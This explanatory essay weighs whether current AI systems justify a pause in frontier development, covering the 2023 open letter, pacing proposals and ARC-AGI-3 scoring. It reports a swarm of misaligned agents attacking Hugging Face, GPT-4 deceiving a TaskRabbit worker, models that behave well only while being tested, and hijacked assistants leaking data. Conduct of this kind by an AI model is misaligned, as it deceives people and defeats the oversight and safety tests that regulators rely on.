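# Whether current AI systems justify a pause in frontier development, and how governments could steer them toward public benefit

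## What a pause would mean, and what counts as a current system

A pause in frontier AI development is a temporary stop to training AI models beyond a stated level of capability, or to some kinds of that training. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. GPT-4 was at the frontier when OpenAI released it in March 2023 but is now far behind it. That same month, the signatories of an open letter called for a six-month stop to training anything more powerful than GPT-4. The idea returned in 2026, largely from inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI development. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed that the work should slow down, but President Trump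 rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, as Homeland Security Newswire reported in *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

Much of the dispute since then has been about what the terms mean. Ed Zitron, who runs the firm EZ Primary Research, complained in MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* that nobody had given a substantive account of what "slowdown" means. Anton Leicht (2026) is more sympathetic to the idea but makes a similar complaint in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He expects governments to try to slow AI soon and thinks they will do it badly unless someone works out beforehand what it involves.

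### How developers train a model and run it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, each of which sets the strength of a connection in a network of simple processing units. Developers set the weights with an algorithm rather than by hand. They feed examples through the network and compare its output with the output they wanted, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

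The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages in training a frontier model. In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any task. In post-training, developers adapt the base model for use. They may train it further on chosen examples, or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

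Inference is the use of a model after it has been trained. The model turns a question into an answer without changing its weights, so people could keep using every existing model even if training stopped. Training and inference differ enough that a group of researchers has proposed chips that would run existing models efficiently but be practically useless for training new ones. Two of them explained the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

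According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when a model runs, and less from making the pretrained model bigger. A pause that covered only pretraining would still let developers improve existing models in the first two ways.

### From the chatbots of 2022 to the agents of 2026

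A model needs other software to become a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters, web access and other software. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 were simple systems. A user typed a message, the system returned text, and the user decided what to do next.

Two changes turned chatbots into agents. One was that developers trained models to reason by writing out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, which helped a great deal with problems that break into parts. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that his team first got results that made them confident of this method in the middle of 2023, only months after the open letter. By July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were solving five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad,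 a gold-medal score.

The other change was that developers gave models tools. They used extra software, called scaffolding, to connect models to web browsers, command lines and stores of notes. An agent built this way works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a page or running a program, the scaffolding carries it out, and the result goes back into the model, which then proposes the next action. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. The user sets the goal and may never look at the hundreds of steps in between, which is much of why agents are both appealing and worrying.

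Public understanding has lagged behind what current systems can do. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) remarked that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He has inside knowledge of this change, but also a commercial interest, because Anthropic sells such models.

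At the end of 2026, a "current system" is usually an agent, meaning a model together with its tools, its permissions and any monitoring around it. The same weights can run a homework helper or a program with access to a company's servers, so whether a system is dangerous depends on all of these parts together.

### Four kinds of restraint

The mildest restraint is a delay by one company. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and said that its largest planned run remained on hold. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). A company can do this immediately and without anyone's consent, but it can also end the delay whenever it likes,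 and its rivals carry on. The delay may also cover only part of the company's work. Anthropic, for example, continued its smaller-scale research (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026).

A pause agreed among developers would bind several companies at once, so that none would fall behind its competitors by being careful. But each company would have to believe that the others were complying. Homeland Security Newswire cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists did much to keep research on new DNA technologies from getting ahead of what people understood about the risks. It adds that commercial rivals rarely show such restraint, and gives the Boeing 737 Max as a case where pressure to catch up with a competitor led to deaths.

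A statement OpenAI published on 30 November 2026 goes part of the way towards such an agreement. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want developers to use the same series of capability thresholds, meaning measured levels of ability, and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first threshold would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

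Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safeguards can keep up, without stopping development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it more precisely as controlling when developers in a particular country, or group of countries, build AIs that exceed a set level of capability. Leicht sorts the possible mechanisms into input limits, which cut the computing power or other resources used to improve models; safety gates, which a developer must clear before going further; and speed limits, which cap progress in a given period. OpenAI had already suggested in an early statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models.

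ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* observes that withholding a finished model from the public does not count as pacing, because the company's capabilities keep growing internally. In practice, pacing can amount to a pause, for example when developers must pass a safety gate that none of them knows how to pass.

A legal ban differs from all of these because the decision belongs to a state, or to several states by treaty. The ban forbids training beyond some level and punishes violators, so it applies even to companies that never agreed to it. If it has an end date or a condition for lifting it, it is also a pause. The proposal for inference-only chips is for a period of about ten years.

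Headlines about AI bosses wanting to "stop" tend to confuse these four with one another. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* compared the November proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that OpenAI wants developers to agree on the limits, while Anthropic wants the law to set them. Neither company proposes to stop development.

### The case for a pause in four premises

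Arguments for a pause come in many versions, but nearly all of them need the following claims.

1. Current systems, or the next ones, have dangerous abilities that existing safeguards do not match.
2. The harm that could result is grave.
3. Developers and governments would use the time gained to reduce that harm.
4. The stop would hold, and would cost less than milder measures would.

"Cost" in premise 4 has to include the harm that the milder measures would not prevent. Otherwise the premise is false almost by definition, since stopping an industry is expensive.

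The argument needs all four premises, so people who agree about the danger can disagree about the remedy. Amodei is the clearest example, since he more or less accepts the first three premises but rejects the fourth. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) supports a version of premises 1 and 2. It describes the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, and warns that within six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He has changed his mind on premise 3. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because models could not yet act as agents or deceive people effectively, which left safety researchers little to study. Today's models give them more to study, and he thinks an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk. Yet *We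 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that careful developers can build AI safely.

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts all four. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals. He and his colleagues do not believe one or two years will be enough to make a superintelligence (a hypothetical system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) reliably do what people intend. They think it will take many years of slower progress, more than the American lead over China allows. So they would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious, and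 then try very hard for an international deal. If that failed, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Whether a pause would hold depends a good deal on China, and guesses differ about how it would affect Chinese developers. Zitron fears that American products would stand still while Chinese developers copied them through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. ChinaTalk also considers distillation but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a slower leader would leave Chinese developers less to follow. It estimates that they are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting everybody to sign an agreement could prove harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold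 War.

Specific cases test these premises better than general argument can. The 2023 letter, the ARC-AGI-3 intelligence test, the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's delay and the proposals for a legal halt each bear on at least one premise. Italy's block on ChatGPT, conditional licensing laws for models, public computing programmes and the trials in schools and clinics bear mostly on the end of premise 4, because they show what measures short of a halt to training can do.

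### Three things people mean by "intelligence"

Much of the dispute over premise 1 is about how intelligent the systems are, and people use "intelligent" to mean at least three different properties.

Often they mean scores across many subjects. By late 2025 leading models scored over 90% on a collection of undergraduate-level exams, from chemistry to law, and over 80% on a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's preferred metric, perplexity, roughly belongs here too. It measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means that the model was on average as unsure as somebody choosing among ten equally likely words. The company calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ". But according to Diario TI, Pachocki has conceded that the figure is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

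Others mean how efficiently a system learns, judged by how much practice it needs before it can handle a task unlike anything in its training. A person who picks up an unfamiliar board game after two rounds has this kind of intelligence, whatever their exam results. A model could in principle score very well on exams but have little of it, because its training covered most of what the exams test.

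The remaining sense is the ability to complete a long task unaided, despite errors and surprises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found a sharp contrast between this ability and the exam scores. On evidence up to December 2025, most experts agreed that AI could not independently complete projects lasting several days. The report also listed mathematics that requires novel insight among the things AI could not do. Such lists go out of date quickly, and a year later Landymore reported that an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, had thrown mathematicians into disarray.

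A system that is more intelligent in any of these three senses is not necessarily more dangerous. A computer worm has none of the three kinds of intelligence and can still shut down a hospital. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. A model can create that risk by explaining things in a chat window, without acting alone or learning anything new. A highly capable agent confined to a test computer may do less damage than a mediocre one that has the administrator's passwords. Besides ability, the danger depends on what the system can reach, who is using it and for what, how many copies are running, and how far its behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, which researchers call alignment. Amodei's warning about the swarm depends on treating capability and alignment separately, because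 he supposes that capability increases while alignment is no worse than in July.

### Steering and suppression

Steering means using rules, public money, purchasing or taxes to change what people build and what they use it for, while development continues. Governments require seat belts, test drivers and tax fuel, for example, while manufacturers keep designing new cars. Suppression means preventing people from making or using a technology. Many countries banned asbestos, for example, because they decided that no way of putting it into buildings was safe enough.

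A pause on training is a temporary form of suppression that leaves the use of existing models alone. Blocking a chatbot in one country, by contrast, stops its use there without affecting training. Pacing is harder to classify. Leicht insists that it is separate from safety legislation, because a government could slow the frontier without imposing burdensome safety requirements on companies, or impose many such requirements without slowing anything. He also thinks pacing could suit people who want AI to advance, since a slower industry is less likely to frighten politicians into a crackdown. If politicians have no workable way to slow development, he expects them to use blunt measures, such as shutting down a laboratory or two or banning the deployment of new models.

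## The 2023 open letter and GPT-4

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Staff at the institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wrote the letter after consulting outside experts, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. More than 1,100 people had signed when Kahn (2023) reported on it a week later, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The institute admitted in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that some early names were false, because the letter had leaked before anyone could check them. Three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed, but the institute's list of prominent signatories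 does not include the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What the signatories asked for

The open letter called on every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and it had to include all the key developers. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. People could keep using GPT-4, and most AI research would continue. Russell complained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that some people had misread the letter as a ban on AI research.

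During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules so that any system that followed them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside auditors would check compliance. Developers would also help governments set up regulators, track large pools of computing power, label AI-generated material, certify systems, assign liability for harm, fund safety research and prepare for economic and political disruption. The Future of Life Institute conceded that the work would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months, but hoped that a pause would at least help create the political will for it.

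The GPT-4 threshold was hard to define. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of language models, signed the letter but asked what counted as "more powerful", and how anyone would know when OpenAI had published no details of GPT-4's design or training data. The institute proposed using the total computation in a training run, which most researchers accepted as a rough guide to a model's power. But outsiders did not have that figure for GPT-4 either, so only OpenAI could have said exactly where the threshold was.

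A limit on computation would also have left developers other ways to improve AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, pointed out that developers were now gaining more from connecting models to other software than from making them larger. OpenAI's early success with step-by-step reasoning came in mid-2023, within the proposed six-month pause, and a cap on the size of training runs might well not have stopped that work.

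### What people claimed for GPT-4

The signatories wrote that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", and they cited two documents. One was OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which drew attention for the model's results on human exams, such as the American bar exam and medical licensing exam. The other was "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, which had invested more than $10 billion in OpenAI. The paper described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

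Bubeck's team had early access to GPT-4. Its training data might have included questions from standard exams, so they made up their own tasks and judged the answers themselves. In the most famous task, they asked for a drawing of a unicorn. The version they tested produced only text, so it had to write code for the drawing. The result was crude but recognisable, and when the researchers removed the horn from the code, the model put one back in the right place. Bubeck said in an interview for Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* that earlier models had not really grasped the concept of a cat or a dog, and that the unicorn persuaded him that GPT-4 "really understood something".

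Inventing a task helps only if the task is new to the model, and nobody outside OpenAI could check that, which was Marcus's main complaint. He called the paper a press release posing as science because its central claim couldn't be tested without access to the training data, and he pointed to existing reports of test material in that data. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had also told him that OpenAI was adding users' experiments to its training data, so a new question might not stay new for long.

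Others objected that the paper claimed too much. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the paper showed "some interesting phenomena" and then made "really over-the-top claims". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* observed that few experts agreed on what AGI is. Marcus asked whether a calculator might also count as an early and incomplete version of AGI.

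The unicorn drawing is decent evidence that GPT-4 could combine things it had learned in ways earlier models could not. It is poor evidence of general intelligence because the researchers chose the tasks, marked the answers and worked for a company with a large stake in the result. They also acknowledged that the model could not plan complex tasks reliably. Later tests that use unfamiliar problems, such as ARC-AGI-3, have fixed rules and scoring. Neither Bubeck's praise of GPT-4 nor the objections to it are much help in judging current models.

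### The reply that GPT-4 was too stupid

Many critics thought the signatories had overrated the model. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told InnovationAus that the problem was that AI was too stupid, not too smart. In Inside Story, an essayist who had declined to sign argued that models like GPT-4 were not about to outsmart or replace humanity. The essayist said they produced untruths and did very stupid things, but could also write personalised propaganda so cheaply, and in such quantities, that it would overwhelm human voices and disrupt elections. The essayist blamed commercial pressure for careless releases, and wanted better guidelines, regulation and public investment in AI rather than a pause.

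In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, an online discussion from April 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that human-level intelligence was a long way off. He estimated that a person reading eight hours a day would need about 22,000 years to read the text used to train a language model. He added that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which no computer could do. This is a fair point about how efficiently such systems learn. LeCun then concluded that it was premature to discuss how to make human-level AI safe, since nobody can design seat belts for a car that does not exist. That conclusion is weaker, because a system can become dangerous well before it learns as efficiently as a teenager.

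Narayanan and Kapoor doubted even the warnings about propaganda. They argued that disinformation had always been harder to spread than to write, and that capable open models had been available for some time without any prominent case of someone using them this way. They worried more that users would trust the models too much. The news site CNET, for example, had drafted 77 articles of financial advice with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them. The two also warned that if an assistant had access to real accounts and systems, an attacker could hijack it to leak personal data or shut systems down, or could even start a worm that spread from model to model.

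None of these harms required a model better than GPT-4, so a pause on training better ones would not have prevented them. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred product-safety and consumer-protection rules suited to each use, so that a search engine and a medical assistant would face different requirements. Their warning about assistants connected to real systems has held up well, but less so their description of losing control of AI as a "sci-fi" worry. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, although GPT-4 could not have done anything similar.

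Some researchers whose work the letter cited as evidence also objected, which was awkward for the institute. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four such experts had expressed concern. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known informally as "Stochastic Parrots". The researchers who wrote it replied in a statement that the research institute DAIR (2023) published on 31 March. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" led people to trust the systems uncritically and shifted responsibility from the companies to the machines. They said the harms that mattered to them were already happening, as companies exploited workers, took other people's data and concentrated power in a few hands. They wanted the law to make developers disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold them responsible for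 their products' output.

Marcus agreed with much of this and signed the letter anyway. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he still described language models as unreliable and not close to AGI. He explained in *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance* that GPT frightened him because it was too stupid to filter out falsehoods and popular enough to spread them. In his view, an unreliable system that would be a nuisance with a few thousand users could damage the social fabric if it had hundreds of millions and was run by secretive companies under almost no regulation. He thought doing nothing was the most foolish option and a brief pause on one kind of project was a modest request.

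This argument has a gap, because if the danger came from models already in use, a pause on training larger ones would not remove it, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out. Marcus complained that most critics offered no alternative, but Narayanan and Kapoor did, and so did "Stochastic Parrots". His signature makes most sense as a demand that somebody start regulating the industry.

### Lost benefits, rivals and unused computing power

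Other critics thought a pause would do harm. The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, by think-tank researchers Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole, lists advances that a pause might delay, including earlier detection of strokes and cancers, treatments for Alzheimer's disease and cheaper energy. Most of these do not obviously depend on a language model larger than GPT-4, and the signatories had not called for a pause on other AI research. The three also wrote that many such advances would take years to reach users anyway. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, made a better version of the argument in his discussion with LeCun. He said a model better than GPT-4 would improve every product built on it, so a delay would leave users of all those products worse off.

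LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research and development alone. He thought they should stop a product if it caused real harm in trials, as they do with drugs and aircraft. Ng added that a government could always make a company shut down its servers, whereas nobody can recall an escaped virus. He therefore rejected the comparison with the 1975 Asilomar conference on DNA research, which the institute had cited as a precedent.

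Ng's argument works for a model that runs only on its owner's servers, but not for one whose weights are publicly available. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model had already leaked, days after its release, and Narayanan and Kapoor reported that a model based on it could run on a 2020 laptop. Contrary to the institute, they concluded that containing such technology was hopeless.

R Street also feared that a pause would help China, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That was probably right, but the reply applies only to a short pause, which leaves less time for the work meant to justify it.

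A less obvious objection to a pause is that unused computing power would build up, which researchers call "compute overhang". *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it in a review of a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous. AI improves partly because researchers find better methods and partly because chips get faster and cheaper. A pause on large training runs would slow research a little, but chips would keep improving at the same rate. When the pause ended, every company would rush to train on the better hardware, and AI would make in one jump progress that would otherwise have been gradual. Gradual progress seems safer, because people can find and fix problems in simpler systems before more powerful ones arrive.

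How much this matters depends on the length of the pause. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every two years. After six months, a developer could buy about 19% more (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19) for the same money. After ten years, it could buy 32 times as much (2^5 = 32). Developers could make the jump larger by stockpiling chips during the pause. The objection is therefore serious for a pause of many years but rather weak against the one the signatories requested.

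It is also hard to reconcile with another objection in the same essay, that companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next large run anyway. If no run would have started during the pause, the pause would have been useless, but it would not have caused a jump.

### Too short, or too early

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading voice in AI safety, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little, though he granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he noted that AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first proposals to its 2023 abilities. He argued that making a superhuman intelligence safe could very reasonably take at least half that long, and that humanity would not get a second try because a failure would kill everyone. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop and the closure of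 the large clusters of chips used for training, and he was willing to see states destroy rogue data centres by airstrike.

His figure of 30 years or more is a guess by analogy, and not everyone accepted the danger behind it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, wrote that he found too many gaps in the story leading from a GPT-5 training run to the death of all life. Even people who shared Yudkowsky's fears had trouble defending the letter as written. According to *Pause For Thought*, the organisers of the debate could find nobody to argue for a plain six-month pause, though many of the participants had signed the letter. The essay calls the letter a watered-down compromise that people signed to show support for one of the positions behind it.

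People who still wanted a pause answered these objections by making it conditional. One proposal was to start the pause just before AI became dangerous, because alignment researchers learn more from advanced models, and end it shortly before less careful rivals caught up. If China were two years behind, the pause would last slightly under two years. A leading company could do this alone by using its own lead for safety work. But perhaps nobody would know when dangerous AI was close or how large the lead was, so supporters advised being very cautious about both.

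David Manheim, one of the participants, suggested a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. It would approve small models quickly but test frontier models for signs of danger, for example by asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. A pause could then last only until the regulator existed, and after that, whether a model went ahead would depend on its test results. This answers the complaint that six months is arbitrary, but it does not help if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves well until it passes. Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried that any pause might be hard to end, because supposedly temporary bans on other technologies had become permanent.

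These proposals make a better case than the letter did for pausing at some point, but they abandon its start date. *Pause For Thought* concludes that a strategic pause would probably not have been six months long and would not have begun in 2023.

### What anyone would have done with the time

No pause followed. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that companies were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them. No government imposed a moratorium on training, though Italy blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. According to Scientific American, OpenAI confirmed in May 2024 that it was training its next-generation model. If it had started no larger run before then, a six-month pause might have had little effect on the company, but outsiders cannot verify when its training runs began.

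In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 gave safety researchers so little to study. He compared slowing down to work on those models' alignment with studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei has an interest in the question, since Anthropic was one of the companies that the signatories wanted to stop. But many supporters of a pause had made the same point in 2023, when they argued for pausing later so that researchers would have better models to work with.

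He overstates it a little. Ng observed in 2023 that training models to follow instructions had already made them much less toxic, so developers had learned something about good behaviour from models weaker than GPT-4. OpenAI's safety document recorded that people could prompt GPT-4 to trick a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs, into solving a test that keeps out bots. This was far short of what agents did in 2026, but it was a kind of deception that researchers could have studied. It is doubtful that six more months of such study would have taught them anything that applies to current agents.

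But the institute wanted the time for more than alignment research. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, gave the key message as "Our societies need time to adapt", and listed new governing institutions, safety standards, better monitoring of hardware and the capacity to audit models as things to work on. A legislature can write a liability law without a deceptive model to experiment on. Amodei partly accepts this. He says in the same passage that more time for public deliberation is surely good, but he counts it only in favour of slowing down now. The outside evaluators he wants AI companies to admit in 2026 resemble the independent auditors the signatories requested in 2023, and people could have started to build that profession then.

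Regulators and auditors could also have started without a pause, since they can work while companies train models. Three and a half years passed between the letter and Amodei's essay, seven times as long as the pause would have lasted. A pause helps them if the technology would otherwise change faster than they can write rules for it, or if stopping creates political will. The institute was counting partly on creating political will, but nobody paused, so there is no evidence that this would have worked. Amodei is therefore probably right about a six-month stop to training in 2023, but his reason does not apply to most of the work that the signatories wanted governments to do.

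## ARC-AGI-3 and what test scores show about intelligence

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that measures how efficiently a person or an AI system learns an unfamiliar game without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, when the best models scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, or 99.9% with different software around it. Microsoft's researchers had judged GPT-4's answers themselves, whereas ARC-AGI-3 uses hidden games and a fixed formula for comparing systems with people. It is therefore better evidence on premise 1 of the case for a pause, or at least on how capable current systems are.

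### Intelligence as efficient learning

The benchmark grew out of *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which François Chollet, one of the foundation's two founders, defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure must account for the knowledge the system started with, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from any it has encountered before. By this definition, a program that masters chess only after millions of games is very skilled but not very intelligent.

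Chollet did not claim to have found the "one true" definition of intelligence. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that a benchmark based on Chollet's definition may only measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

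Chollet's earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, had a similar problem. Their puzzles were still pictures. The test taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids, worked out the rule that turned one grid into the other, and applied it to a new grid. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first test and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). But ARC Prize believes that developers had trained models, deliberately or not, on so many similar puzzles that the tests no longer required much adaptation. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

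The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes this episode and what the designers changed. Only 25 of the new games are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly work by different rules, so practice on the public ones should help less. ARC Prize officially scores commercial models on 55 of the hidden games, called the "semi-private" set.

### One game, level by level

One of the public games is identified only by a code, ls20, because a descriptive name might give away the rules. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys. Nobody explains what the coloured shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

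*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes how the game ls20 changes from level to level. On the first level, the player has to learn to move, find an object that changes the shape of a key, and discover that the key must have the right shape before the exit will open. The second level adds pellets that top up a limited supply of moves. On the third, the key also has a colour. In the paper's version, the player can see only part of the grid by the eighth level. The game gives no hints, and a player who runs out of moves before completing a level has to start it again.

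Random key presses win the first level about once in 355 tries. The designers accept some lucky wins on opening levels but set a much stricter standard for later levels.

Early models often identified what a key did but not what it was for. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 misidentified ls20 as the arcade game Breakout and scored nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level of another game in 37 moves while acting on a false theory that a click teleported its character. The theory stopped working on the second level, which required the player to push objects and match shapes, but the model kept using it and got no further.

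### How the scoring works

For each level that a model completes, ARC Prize compares its number of moves, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)², up to a maximum of 115%

A level that the model does not complete scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose a model completes only the first three of these levels. It matches the human baseline on the first, takes twice as many moves as the baseline on the second, and takes four times as many on the third. Its scores on those levels are 100%, 25% and 6.25%, and its score for the game is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 6.25) ÷ 15, or about 11%.

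A score of 7.8% therefore does not mean that a model won 7.8% of the games. Alberto made roughly this mistake in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* when he wrote that a model with that score solved fewer than one game in ten. The formula is meant to penalise trial and error, and does so heavily. It counts only moves in the game, so thinking carries no penalty.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it, though six or more finished many of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, so it leaves out those who failed. A forum user who read the whole paper, momom2, complained that the method guarantees high human scores and punishes anything slightly worse.

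The contrast at launch between "100%" for people and under 1% for machines exaggerated the gap, though the gap was still very large. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low figure, but its estimate is more plausible than Alberto's claim that people reliably score above 90%, because half of those who complete a level take at least as many moves as the baseline and some people never finish.

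### From 0.50% to 62.7%

ARC Prize has also changed its scoring since the launch. It originally used the second-best of ten human players as the baseline, so one unusually quick or lucky player could set the standard for a level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation switched to the median player for this reason. Under the original baseline, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. After the rescoring, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the launch models, 0.50%.

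Scores changed little at first, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.8 at 1.5%. Then GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September. The change in scoring does not explain this rise, because the 0.50% score already reflects that change.

A change in what developers trained for might explain some of the gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* pointed out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the games' format became public and could have trained it on similar games. ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning.

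*Witness* (2026), a separate set of puzzle games with similar scoring, provides a check on the ARC-AGI-3 result. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Anthropic's Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Training on games of this type would explain this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that Anthropic trained the model on them. Opus 5 is probably better at learning new games than Opus 4.8, but by less than the jump from 1.5% to 30.2% suggests.

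### Why Astra has two scores

A harness is the software around a model during a test. In ARC-AGI-3, it shows the model the grid, passes on the model's moves and controls what information the model retains. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a harness can also supply tools, organise planning and run code, so two people testing the same model may be testing rather different systems.

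ARC Prize had a good reason for wanting to minimize help from harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for a few of the public games, and with it Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had supplied much of the strategy, and it did not carry over to the second game.

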